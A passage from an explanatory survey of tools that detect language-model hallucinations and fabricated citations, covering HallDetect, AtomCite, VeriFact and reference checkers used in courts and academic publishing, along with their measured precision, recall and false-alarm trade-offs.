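The two maxima can come from different passages. A score near 1 means that some passage clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it. For a response with *n* claims, the hallucination score is

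*H* = 1 − (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) if every score is positive, and

*H* = 1 if any score is zero or negative.

HallDetect flags the response if *H* is at least 0.5.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news report about a city's transit plan. In the report, Mayor Ortiz praises a planned light-rail extension and a council member votes against it. A model's summary makes three claims, for which they give these illustrative probabilities:

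| Claim | Strongest support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

Two scores are negative, so *H* is 1 and HallDetect flags the summary. It also records which passage produced each probability, so a reviewer can go straight to the sentence where the mayor praises the plan.

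Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the rule as one in which a single confident contradiction flags the response. The formula is stricter, which is how the method catches invented details. The report does not mention parking, and the entailment model rated every passage mostly neutral towards that claim, but a score of −0.15 would have been enough to flag the summary by itself.

It is also a fragile way to catch them, because a claim that the source does not address will score close to zero, and the score could be positive or negative. Suppose a response has nine claims that score 0.9 and one invented detail. If the detail scores −0.01, *H* is 1, but if it scores +0.01, *H* is 0.43 and the response passes.

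### What the strict rule costs

An alternative is to average the scores and flag a response if 1 minus the average is at least 0.5. The three scores above average 0.02, so this rule would flag the summary too. But if the summary had seven more claims that each scored 0.89, the average would rise to 0.63 and the summary would pass with both errors in it. HallDetect's rule prevents added claims from masking an error, as long as the error is among the claims extracted and scores zero or below.

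The price is false alarms, which become more likely with every claim. If the verifier wrongly gives a correct claim a score of zero or less with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of flagging a response with *n* correct claims is at least

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| False alarm rate per claim | 3 claims | 5 claims | 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
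| 27% | 61% | 79% | 96% |

The last row uses a rate that Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) measured in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They checked claims from RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Their verifier was a general language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, rather than an entailment model. It caught 1,035 of 1,206 unsupported claims (86% recall), but also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 other claims (27%). Of 176 answers that the annotators considered free of errors, 83.5% had at least one claim flagged and then deleted or replaced.

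These figures look worse than they should for two reasons. An earlier detector had wrongly flagged all 176 answers, so they were not typical. The original annotators had also missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Some of the 1,549 false alarms were therefore probably real errors. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim would flag two in five correct responses with ten claims.

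Raising HallDetect's threshold of 0.5 would not remove these false alarms, because *H* is exactly 1 whenever any claim scores zero or less. A user could instead lower the cut-off for single claims, for example by flagging only scores below −0.5. In the transit example, this cut-off alone would still catch the claim about the mayor but not the one about the invented parking.

The strict rule therefore suits someone who must release or withhold a whole response. For a table of extracted data, the scores for individual claims are more useful.

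### How well it did

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on four datasets, using three models to extract the claims. The table gives the results with Gemma 2 9B. F1 combines precision and recall as F1@K does, but here both measure how well HallDetect flags whole responses. The baseline is the same entailment model applied once to the full source and full response.

| Dataset | Baseline F1 | HallDetect F1 | Precision | Recall |
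|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.638 | 0.771 | 0.643 | 0.961 |
| FalseSum (summaries with planted errors) | 0.465 | 0.731 | 0.593 | 0.952 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical answers) | 0.429 | 0.632 | 0.467 | 0.980 |
| TofuEval (dialogue summaries) | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.209 | 0.818 |

HallDetect found nearly all the faulty responses in three of the datasets, but more than a third of its flags on the news summaries were false alarms, as were almost four-fifths of those on the dialogue summaries. High recall alone means little, since a program that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. Another baseline, which compared each news summary with five newly generated ones, had a recall of 0.997 and an F1 of 0.725, so HallDetect's lead over it came entirely from better precision.

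The datasets label only whole responses, so a faulty response counts as caught even if HallDetect flagged one of its correct claims and missed the error. HallDetect's recall for individual claims is therefore unknown.

The whole-text baseline shows why scoring claims separately helps. On the news summaries, its precision was 0.833 but its recall was only 0.517, probably because one wrong statement has little effect on the verdict when the rest of the summary is accurate. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scoring, because HallDetect, unlike the baseline, also divides the source into passages.

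Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting single sentences into two to four facts. Doing so raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4. HallDetect's baseline, however, judges an entire summary at once, so most of the benefit of splitting may come from separating the sentences, with little more to gain from splitting each one further.

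HallDetect's results also depended on the model that extracted the claims. On PubMedQA, with the same verifier, F1 was 0.672 with Llama 3.1 and 0.455 with Mistral. With Mistral, HallDetect did worse than a simple measure of similarity in meaning between the source and the answer, which scored 0.603.

Oukelmoun and colleagues also asked the three small models to judge the news summaries directly. Gemma 2 reached an F1 of 0.589 and Llama 3.1 only 0.321. These are compressed models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current language model would verify claims. The most important gap is that the researchers did not test HallDetect against MiniCheck or AlignScore. They call a test against MiniCheck the most important next experiment.

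### Trained verifiers against a method without training

The nearest substitute is a comparison by Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. Bouke tested trained verifiers against a method that needs no verifier at all. An ordinary language model calculates how probable each word of a sentence is, once with the source in front of it and once without. For a sentence *y* of |*y*| tokens, the score is the average difference:

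gap(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) Σ [log *p*(token | source, earlier tokens) − log *p*(token | earlier tokens)].

If the sentence came from the source, removing the source should make the sentence's words much less probable. For example, the figure of 240 adults is hard to guess without the trial report. A small drop in probability suggests that the sentence does not depend on the source, so the method flags it.

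Bouke measured how well each method ranks sentences. The figures below are the probability that a method rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing scores 0.5. RAGBench consists of short answers to questions.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Standard entailment model on five passages | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
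| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, prompted as a judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The training-free method was competitive with the standard entailment model but not with the stronger verifiers. It did worst on short answers, because a language model can often produce the answer without the source. "Paris is the capital of France" is highly probable with or without a source, so the method may flag it even if the source contains it. The method can also miss an invented sentence on the source's topic, because such a sentence can become less probable when the source is removed.

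With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, context sensitivity scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. MiniCheck scored 0.831 using less than twice as much computation as context sensitivity. Anyone who can run MiniCheck has little reason to choose context sensitivity, except perhaps for material far from MiniCheck's training data. Bouke did not test such material.

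The entailment model in the second row has the same architecture as HallDetect's, but it was trained differently and received 5 passages per source instead of up to 31. The gap between its score and MiniCheck's suggests that HallDetect would improve with a better verifier. Switching to MiniCheck would not be straightforward, because HallDetect's formula requires a probability of contradiction, which MiniCheck does not provide.

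Bouke also found that it was better to rank answers by their most suspicious sentence than by the average across their sentences. On RAGTruth, the average scored 0.736 and the most suspicious sentence 0.814. The corresponding scores on TofuEval were 0.608 and 0.697. On RAGBench, the difference was too small to be sure of.

### Which errors get through

Of the five claims in the migraine example, HallDetect should flag the changed number and the misattributed opinion as contradictions, and the invented dose because no passage supports it. It should also flag swapped names as contradictions. These are inferences from the design, because Oukelmoun and colleagues do not report recall for each type of error. Like any check against the source, HallDetect would pass the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia if the source said so, and it would miss omissions.

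Claims that combine several passages are harder to check. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. According to the source, only the free trial can be extended, only new users who have verified their identity are eligible, and eligible users can have one extension of seven days. These rules are in three separate sentences, and no short passage supports the whole claim, so a checker that looks only at short passages will wrongly flag it. HallDetect includes the full source among its passages, but its entailment model has to connect the three sentences in a single step.

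Yu and colleagues' program checks each claim against overlapping passages and then has a language model reread the entire source. On the 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers, this second reading raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 and barely changed precision, which went from 0.851 to 0.845. On a larger set, recall also rose, but precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781. The second reading can keep correct claims, like the one about the free trial, from being wrongly flagged, but its main effect was to flag more answers.

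In *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and separates those the source directly states or refutes from those that require inference. MiniCheck and a second small verifier check the first group, and HalluTree rejects a claim only if both verifiers reject it, a more lenient rule than HallDetect's. For the second group, GPT-4o lists supporting facts, arranges them into a chain of reasoning and checks each step. For example, if the source dates the first synthesis of aspirin to 1897, GPT-4o can conclude that this happened over a century ago. A reviewer can read the chain to see which step failed. However, the method requires many calls to a large model, and GPT-4o may add background knowledge to the chain, in which case the claim is not checked against the source alone.

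Oomen and colleagues tested HalluTree on five datasets from LLM-AggreFact. Its balanced accuracy averaged 74.6%, compared with 73.5% for the MiniCheck model it uses and 76.1% for a later MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims of which 58% required inference, HalluTree scored 83.7% and the larger MiniCheck 83.0%, a negligible difference on 358 examples. When the researchers switched off the reasoning and sent every claim to the two small verifiers, HalluTree still scored 80.1% on WiCE.

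The reasoning step made a bigger difference on a set of news summaries that required hardly any inference. Only about 2% of the claims went to that step, yet switching it off lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 58.4%. The sorting rule may explain this. Oomen and colleagues have GPT-4o send the reasoning step every claim that is about the source's subject but is neither stated nor refuted by the source, which can include invented details as well as valid inferences. Part of HalluTree's advantage may therefore come from catching additions that the two small verifiers miss, rather than from following arguments across several passages.

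## AtomCite and VeriFact: finding the evidence in long documents and records

HallDetect compares each claim with every part of its source. That works for a news story, but a case file or a patient's hospital record can be much longer than an entailment model can take in, and little of it is relevant to any one claim. A program checking claims against such a source first has to find the right page or note, and it may miss evidence that the source contains.

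Failed searches mostly cause false alarms. Suppose a search finds the supporting passage for 90% of correct claims, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Then 85.5% of correct claims pass (0.90 × 0.95), and the false alarm rate is 14.5%. A perfect verifier would reduce it to 10%. Failed searches matter less for invented claims, which have no support to find. A wrong claim can still pass if the search returns an old mistake in the record without the later correction.

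AtomCite makes the search easier by starting from a page number given in the answer. VeriFact has no such starting point and searches a patient's whole record.

### How AtomCite checks a cited page

Language models that answer questions about long documents often cite a page for each claim. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on this task, using 150 documents, mostly scans. Depending on the model, 45% to 61% of the claims that contained the right answer appeared to cite a wrong page. A later audit confirmed about three-quarters of these apparent errors.

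AtomCite checks such citations and repairs them. It takes the document as given, so it does not check whether a cited work exists. A simple program first pairs each claim with its cited page. A language model then compares the claim with the page's text in one call and with an image of the page in another. If one comparison verifies the claim and the other finds it false, AtomCite keeps the claim and flags the conflict. In milder disagreements, such as when the text comparison finds no support, AtomCite uses the result of the image comparison.

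If the cited page does not support the claim, AtomCite checks the two pages on either side. It uses them only to suggest a new page number, not to change the verdict, because otherwise a wrong citation would pass whenever the right page was nearby. A fixed rule then determines whether to keep the claim, correct its page number or remove the claim.

Despite its name, AtomCite checks each claim whole. When Qian and colleagues split claims into smaller facts and required support for all of them, the program wrongly flagged about 10% of correct claims that contained one fact, 31% of those with two and 79% of those with three or more. If it had made independent mistakes on 10% of facts, it would have flagged only 19% of correct claims with two facts and 27% of those with three. AtomCite accepted about 90% of the correct multi-fact claims when it checked them whole, so the claims themselves were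 not unusually hard. Splitting must therefore have made the facts harder to verify, perhaps by removing context.

### Why it reads the page image

A text-only checker depends on text recognition software, which turns a picture of a page into characters and can misread handwriting, skip a stamp or scramble a table. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the text-only version of AtomCite flagged a claim about the fat content of safflower. A table on the cited page supports the claim, but the extracted text had lost the table's columns.

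To measure the effect, they built a test set of 928 claims, leaving 318 correctly cited and planting errors in the rest: wrong page numbers (362), unsupported additions (113), invented claims (82) and altered values (53). The table gives the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Standard" recognition was mostly Tesseract, a widely used free program, and MinerU 2.5 is a newer program.

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy | Correct claims accepted |
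|---|---|---|
| Standard recognition, plain text | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Standard recognition, with layout markers | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| MinerU, plain text | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| MinerU, with layout markers | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Text and page image | 93.7% | 90.4% |

These figures imply that the plain-text version caught about 97% of the planted errors and the full version about 95%. The image helped almost entirely by preventing the checker from rejecting correct claims, which the plain-text version did two times in five. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern, and the full version was 93.0% accurate with each.

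Poor text recognition explains only some of the gap. Of the checked quotations that AtomCite had used to support claims the text-only version missed, 66% appeared word for word in the extracted text, but the model did not connect them to the claims. Layout markers, which label regions, reading order and table cells, barely helped. Models may be better at matching a figure to its heading in a picture than in a long string of tagged text.

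AtomCite can reach the wrong verdict when it lets the image decide. With Gemini, exactly one of the two readings verified the claim in 91 of the milder disagreements, and it was the image reading in 90 of those. The image reading matched the test labels 87% of the time and led AtomCite to the wrong verdict in the remaining cases. Qian and colleagues got worse results when they let the more negative reading decide, with AtomCite accepting only 65.0% of correct claims.

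The full version cost about 2.4 cents per citation with Gemini, compared with 0.9 cents for text with layout markers. Cheaper models from the same three companies did about as well at roughly a third of the price.

### The audit that reversed the ranking

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so Qian and colleagues also tested the verifiers on citations that the six models had produced on their own. An automatic rule marked a citation as an error if the claim contained the right answer but the cited page was not on a list of pages known to hold it. This gave 2,468 apparent errors. The text-only version looked like the better verifier on this test, catching 89% to 90% of them compared with 79% to 82% for AtomCite.

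The rule was often wrong because the same information can appear on more than one page of a document. The original question sets listed one page per answer. A search program had added 505 more pages, but it could still miss some, such as a summary that repeated a figure. Two annotators therefore reviewed all 914 claims on which any tested verifier had disagreed with the rule, seeing only the claim and an image of the cited page. After the audit, 1,909 of the apparent errors still counted as errors, while 450 turned out to be supported. The researchers excluded the other 109 because the annotators disagreed on them.

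The reversal is easiest to follow in counts. These are calculated from the published rates for Gemini.

| | AtomCite | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 1,909 errors | 1,865 (97.7%) | 1,903 (99.7%) |
| Flagged among the 450 supported claims | 25 (5.5%) | 197 (43.8%) |
| Apparent recall if all 2,359 count as errors | 80% | 89% |

Under the automatic labels, the text-only version's 197 false alarms counted as successes, because every claim in the set was labeled an error. After the audit, the text-only version still caught slightly more errors than AtomCite, but it did so by rejecting 43.8% to 49.3% of the supported claims across the three companies' models. With the same models, AtomCite caught 97.3% to 98.6% of the errors and rejected 5.4% to 12.3% of the supported claims.

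However, AtomCite's false alarm rates are probably too low because of how supported claims were selected for annotators to review. AtomCite had accepted about 443 of the 450 with at least one of the three models. If AtomCite wrongly flagged a supported claim with all three, and the other verifiers flagged it too, nobody disputed the automatic label and the claim remained labelled an error. A sample of 50 undisputed claims contained no wrong labels, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 7.3% being wrong. Qian and colleagues calculate that in this worst case the false alarm rates would be 24% to 30% for AtomCite and 55% to 60% for the text-only version, which would not change the ranking. The rate of roughly 10% on the planted test set is a better guide to what users should expect, because the labels there did not depend on any verifier.

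All the errors that AtomCite missed were claims that the page partly supported. For example, a claim might state a trial's size and length when the page gives only its size. AtomCite judges the sentence as a whole, so it can miss an unsupported detail when the rest is accurate. The errors included 240 partly supported claims, and AtomCite missed 11% to 22% of them, depending on the model. The version that split claims into facts caught 98.6% to 99.4% of all the errors, but had false alarm rates of 11.1% to 19.5%.

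### Repairing the citation

On the test set with planted errors, AtomCite's corrections raised the share of correct citations from 34% to between 87% and 90% and preserved about 92% of the correct claims. The starting share was low because the researchers had planted errors in two-thirds of the claims.

AtomCite improved results overall but had a serious weakness. Of the 362 claims with a wrong page number, 111 had their evidence more than two pages away, where AtomCite could not find it. Its rule was to remove these claims, even though they were true and the document supported them. It found the exact page for about 70% of the other 251. In a test with the version that splits claims, widening the search from two pages either side to five lowered the share of reachable pages it found from 65% to 39%, partly because the program never examined more than five pages in total.

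Qian and colleagues warn that a mistaken removal deletes truthful content and that a new page number can make an invented claim look credible. They recommend that a person confirm removals when the stakes are high. For extracted data, searching the whole document before removing anything would be safer still.

### How VeriFact searches a patient's record

A hospital record has no page numbers to start from, and the evidence for one claim may be in several notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built VeriFact, a program that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the notes in the patient's record.

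VeriFact splits both the summary and the notes into short statements. For each summary statement, a search program finds statements from the notes that are similar in meaning or share words with it, and a second model ranks them by relevance. A language model receives up to 50 of them, along with the type and time of each note, and gives a verdict with a reason. The verdict is "supported" if the notes fully support the statement, "not supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "not addressed" if they do not mention the matter.

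In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a 77-year-old man on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact correctly returned "not supported". A reader would easily miss this error, since the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

Splitting sometimes created new errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The extraction model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. But extraction cleaned up doctors' notes well. In human-written summaries, 19.8% of sentences could not be true or false, usually because they were fragments or too vague, compared with 0.4% of the extracted atomic claims.

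### Agreement with clinicians

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues took the records of 100 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one by the original doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, the same model that VeriFact used to split and judge them. The summaries yielded 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some atomic claims. Twenty-five clinicians labelled them, three per statement, and the majority label became the standard. Where all three differed, other physicians decided. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label, which shows why hospitals would want a program to do it. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later release of the data, which has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from newer models.

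| Statements | Clinicians with one another | VeriFact with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summary, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model's summary, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor's summary, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Doctor's summary, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. The comparison is unfair in two ways. The 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims, on which VeriFact was only 0.3 points ahead. VeriFact's figure also measures agreement with a majority vote, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement with one another. A majority vote is easier to agree with because it removes individual mistakes.

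We can estimate the size of the second effect. If three-way splits were rare, 88.5% agreement between pairs means that all three clinicians agreed on about 83% of the atomic claims and one was outvoted on the other 17%. A typical clinician would match the majority about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. The same calculation for sentences gives 92%, compared with 92.7% for VeriFact. This comparison favours the clinicians somewhat because each of them helped to form the majority, but it also favours VeriFact because its figures are the best of 72 configurations tested on the same statements. VeriFact seems roughly as good as one clinician on sentences and perhaps a little worse on atomic claims.

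Clinicians agreed much less often on possible errors. For atomic claims from the model's summaries, they agreed only 34.0% of the time when at least one of them had chosen "not supported". When one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, pairwise agreement is 33.3%, so the panel was typically divided on a suspected error. The high overall figures therefore mostly reflect agreement about correct statements, and they do not measure what share of errors VeriFact would catch.

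VeriFact also had trouble separating its two negative verdicts, "not supported" and "not addressed". When it checked the summary of the man with septic shock, it found no mention in his record of a history of cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, or of vomiting, but it labeled the first "not supported" and the second "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged the two labels, agreement on the doctors' summaries rose to 79.2% for atomic claims and 78.5% for sentences. However, merging loses useful information, because a statement missing from the record may be new and belong there.

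Like other claim checkers, VeriFact cannot detect omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a way to look for them, in which clinicians list the key facts a summary should contain and several language models vote on whether each one is there. The vote's chance-corrected agreement with a panel of seven physicians was 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. Clinicians have to write a list for every case, so the method is more practical for testing a summarising program than for checking each summary.

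### What "not found" means

When VeriFact finds no evidence for a claim, the claim may be invented, the search may have missed evidence that is in the record, or the record may be incomplete. VeriFact gives the same verdict in all three cases.

VeriFact's results show how often searches can fail. The figures below are for atomic claims from the model's summaries, with the two negative labels merged. Only the number of retrieved statements changes between them.

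| Statements retrieved | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 72.1% | 78.2% | 86.0% | 89.3% |

When VeriFact retrieved five statements, it disagreed with the clinicians on more than a quarter of the claims. Retrieving more statements removed over half of those disagreements without changing the model that judged the claims. Agreement was still improving at 50 statements, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. Repeating the search with a higher limit is a sensible precaution whenever the verdict is "not found". If the claim still has no support, it is more likely to be invented or missing from the record.

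Searching only the notes from the current hospital stay lowered agreement from 89.3% to 84.1%, even though the model had written its summaries from those notes alone. Earlier notes may describe long-standing conditions in words that are easier to match. They can also be out of date. VeriFact treats both old and new notes as true, but Chung and colleagues point out that records contain misdiagnoses and copied text, and that a mistake can remain in an old note after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one.

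A database query can show more reliably that something is absent. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate each claim into a query on the patient's structured data. For the claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the query looks up the patient's medications in a medical knowledge base and finds that one of them, nitroprusside, is a vasodilator. A query examines every row of a table, not just the 50 most similar statements, so if it is correct and returns nothing, the table contains no such drug. But it can't find what a doctor recorded only in free text, and a badly translated claim can also return nothing.

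A search can't find evidence in notes that are missing from the record. The records in VeriFact's test came from intensive care, radiology and cardiology, and lacked notes from ordinary wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had seen those notes and talked to the patients, so much of what they wrote had no support in the test record. The same problem would arise with a patient who has just moved to a new hospital. Deleting every unsupported statement would then remove information that only the doctor had.

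AtomCite has complete documents but searches at most five pages of them. A "not found" result is therefore good evidence that the citation is wrong, but much weaker evidence that the claim is wrong.

### Checking by supporting quotation

Another way to reduce searching is to have the extracting model quote the passage that supports each value. An ordinary text search can then check whether the quotation is in the document, which catches invented passages with little computation and without a second language model.

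Exact matching fails when text recognition has misread a character, so programs often accept near matches. When Qian and colleagues searched for repeated evidence, they accepted passages that were at least 85% similar. This threshold is too loose for data extraction unless the program also requires numbers to match exactly. For example, "The trial enrolled 420 adults with migraine" is more than 90% identical, character by character, to the same sentence with the correct figure of 240.

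A wrong answer can also come with a genuine quotation. Suppose someone asks how many patients in the migraine trial took the placebo, and the model answers "240", quoting the sentence that gives the trial's total enrolment. The quotation contains the number, but it answers a different question. Qian and colleagues found this kind of error when they tried a text-only version of AtomCite on two sets of short answers. The wrong answers were typically phrases copied from the passage, and the program accepted them. On one set, its accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 75.3% for the same kind of model asked directly for a verdict.

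The remedy is to combine each value with the question it answers and check the resulting claim, in this case "240 patients took the placebo". *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* does this for CIViC, a database of findings about genetic variants in cancer. Its dataset, CIViC-Fact, turns the fields of a database entry, such as the variant, the disease and the therapy, into a claim. A curator marked the relevant passages in the scientific paper behind the entry. With these passages, researchers can check whether a search program finds the right evidence before they ask a language model for a verdict, so they can tell a failed search from a bad judgement.

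## Citation checkers in courts and publishing

A citation contains three claims: that a work exists, that details such as its authors, date and page numbers are right, and that it supports the sentence that cites it. A program can test the first two by looking the work up in a database, so part of checking a citation is unusually easy. Testing the third requires reading the source. AtomCite tests whether pages within one document support the sentences that cite them, but for most citations the checker first has to find the cited work.

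In an example from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. That paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Looking up the reference would not reveal this error, because the paper exists and the model gave its details correctly.

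A claim can pass all three tests and still be false, because the cited source may be wrong. In law, a later court may also have overturned the cited decision. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends checking for this with a citator, a service that records whether a decision is still good law.

### How common the errors are

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has tracked such incidents since April 2025. His database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination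 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has reached 100, including suspected cases.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so its total leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

The number of new cases is falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The latest figure may rise as he finds more decisions. The decline may also overstate the improvement if models now invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones. Misstatements are harder to catch because a judge has to read the cited case to notice them, rather than just find that it doesn't exist.

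The numbers in academic publishing are much larger. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Consultants have had the same trouble. Hale (June 2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, warned that hallucinated citations were becoming more common.

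### Looking up a case or a paper

A citation to a US court decision shows where the decision is published. For example, "171 F.4th 920" means page 920 in volume 171 of the fourth series of the *Federal Reporter*. The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database that can look up such citations. According to Hicks, its service for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file and flags those it cannot find.

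An invented citation may happen to point to a real case, so the program should also compare the case names. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court found citations that led to different cases, as well as fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) describes a commercial checker, RealityCheck, that checks volume numbers, courts and case names against legal databases before it uses any AI.

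Academic references are less uniform. Many have no identifying number, and a program that searches by title has to allow for typing errors. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used title searches to check references in 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Text recognition software read the reference lists, and a second program split the resulting 741,656 references into title, authors and other fields. They kept the references that mentioned the preprint site arXiv, the conferences' publisher (the Association for Computational Linguistics, or ACL) or an ACL conference, and searched for their titles in four databases.

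For two titles *s*₁ and *s*₂, the program calculated

similarity = 1 − *d*/max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|),

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and |*s*| is a title's length in characters. It flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title could therefore contain six wrong characters and still match.

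The threshold is strict enough to reject some real works. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, lists one paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", leaving out the last three words, "language generation tasks". The full title has 86 characters and the short one 60, so the similarity is 1 − 26/86, or 0.70. The checker would therefore flag a reference copied from that entry.

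Matching by title tests only whether a work exists, so a real title with invented authors would pass. Sakai and colleagues checked the flagged references by hand and counted one as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two of its details, such as the authors and page numbers, differed from the closest match. One cited article did not exist, but its link opened a real paper on another subject. A program that checked only whether links work would have accepted the reference.

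Researchers confirmed at least one invented reference in each of 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and it was 3.7% at the last of the six conferences. The true numbers are probably higher, because the program skipped most kinds of reference and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

### Real works that look invented

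Nine in ten of the papers the program flagged had no confirmed invented reference. The figures below show what an organiser would find by investigating only papers with at least a given number of flagged references. Precision is the share of investigated papers with a confirmed invented reference. The last column is the share of all 295 affected papers that the organiser would find.

| Minimum flags | Papers to investigate | Precision | Affected papers found |
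|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 694 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 168 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 | 77 | 77% | 20% |

The figure in the first row is necessarily 100% because the researchers examined only flagged papers. Sakai and colleagues recommend further checks on any paper with three or four flags. This threshold saves a lot of work but misses at least two-thirds of the affected papers, most of which contain only one or two suspicious references among many good ones.

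False alarms add up over a long list of references, as they do with HallDetect's strict rule. The program flagged 0.55% of all references but 15% of the papers with no confirmed fabricated references. Many of these flags came from text recognition errors, incorrectly split references or titles that differed slightly from the database entry.

Databases may also lack some real works, so "not found" is a reason to search elsewhere, as it is with a patient's record. The researchers concentrated on ACL papers and preprints partly because neighbouring fields lack an equally consistent catalogue. Old books, local reports and articles in less widely used languages would presumably cause more false alarms.

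Databases can also make the opposite mistake and list a paper that does not exist. Google Scholar listed one on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 ACL conference, and at least two real papers cite it. A program that relied on Google Scholar would have accepted the reference. A checker should therefore prefer the publisher's own records to a search engine that gathers entries from elsewhere.

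This is one reason Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. An author may have copied a bad entry from a search engine without using AI. They suggest giving authors a checking tool before submission and asking for corrections when only a few references are wrong. That seems right when most of a program's flags are mistaken, although an author who cites a non-existent paper has not read it.

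### Checking what the source supports

A citation can point to a real source and still misrepresent it. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that his court filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider misrepresenting a case equivalent to inventing one, because both rely on made-up law.

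Court rules do not always make the distinction clear. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a rule that requires verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers the first two tests, but a lawyer could argue that it does not cover the third.

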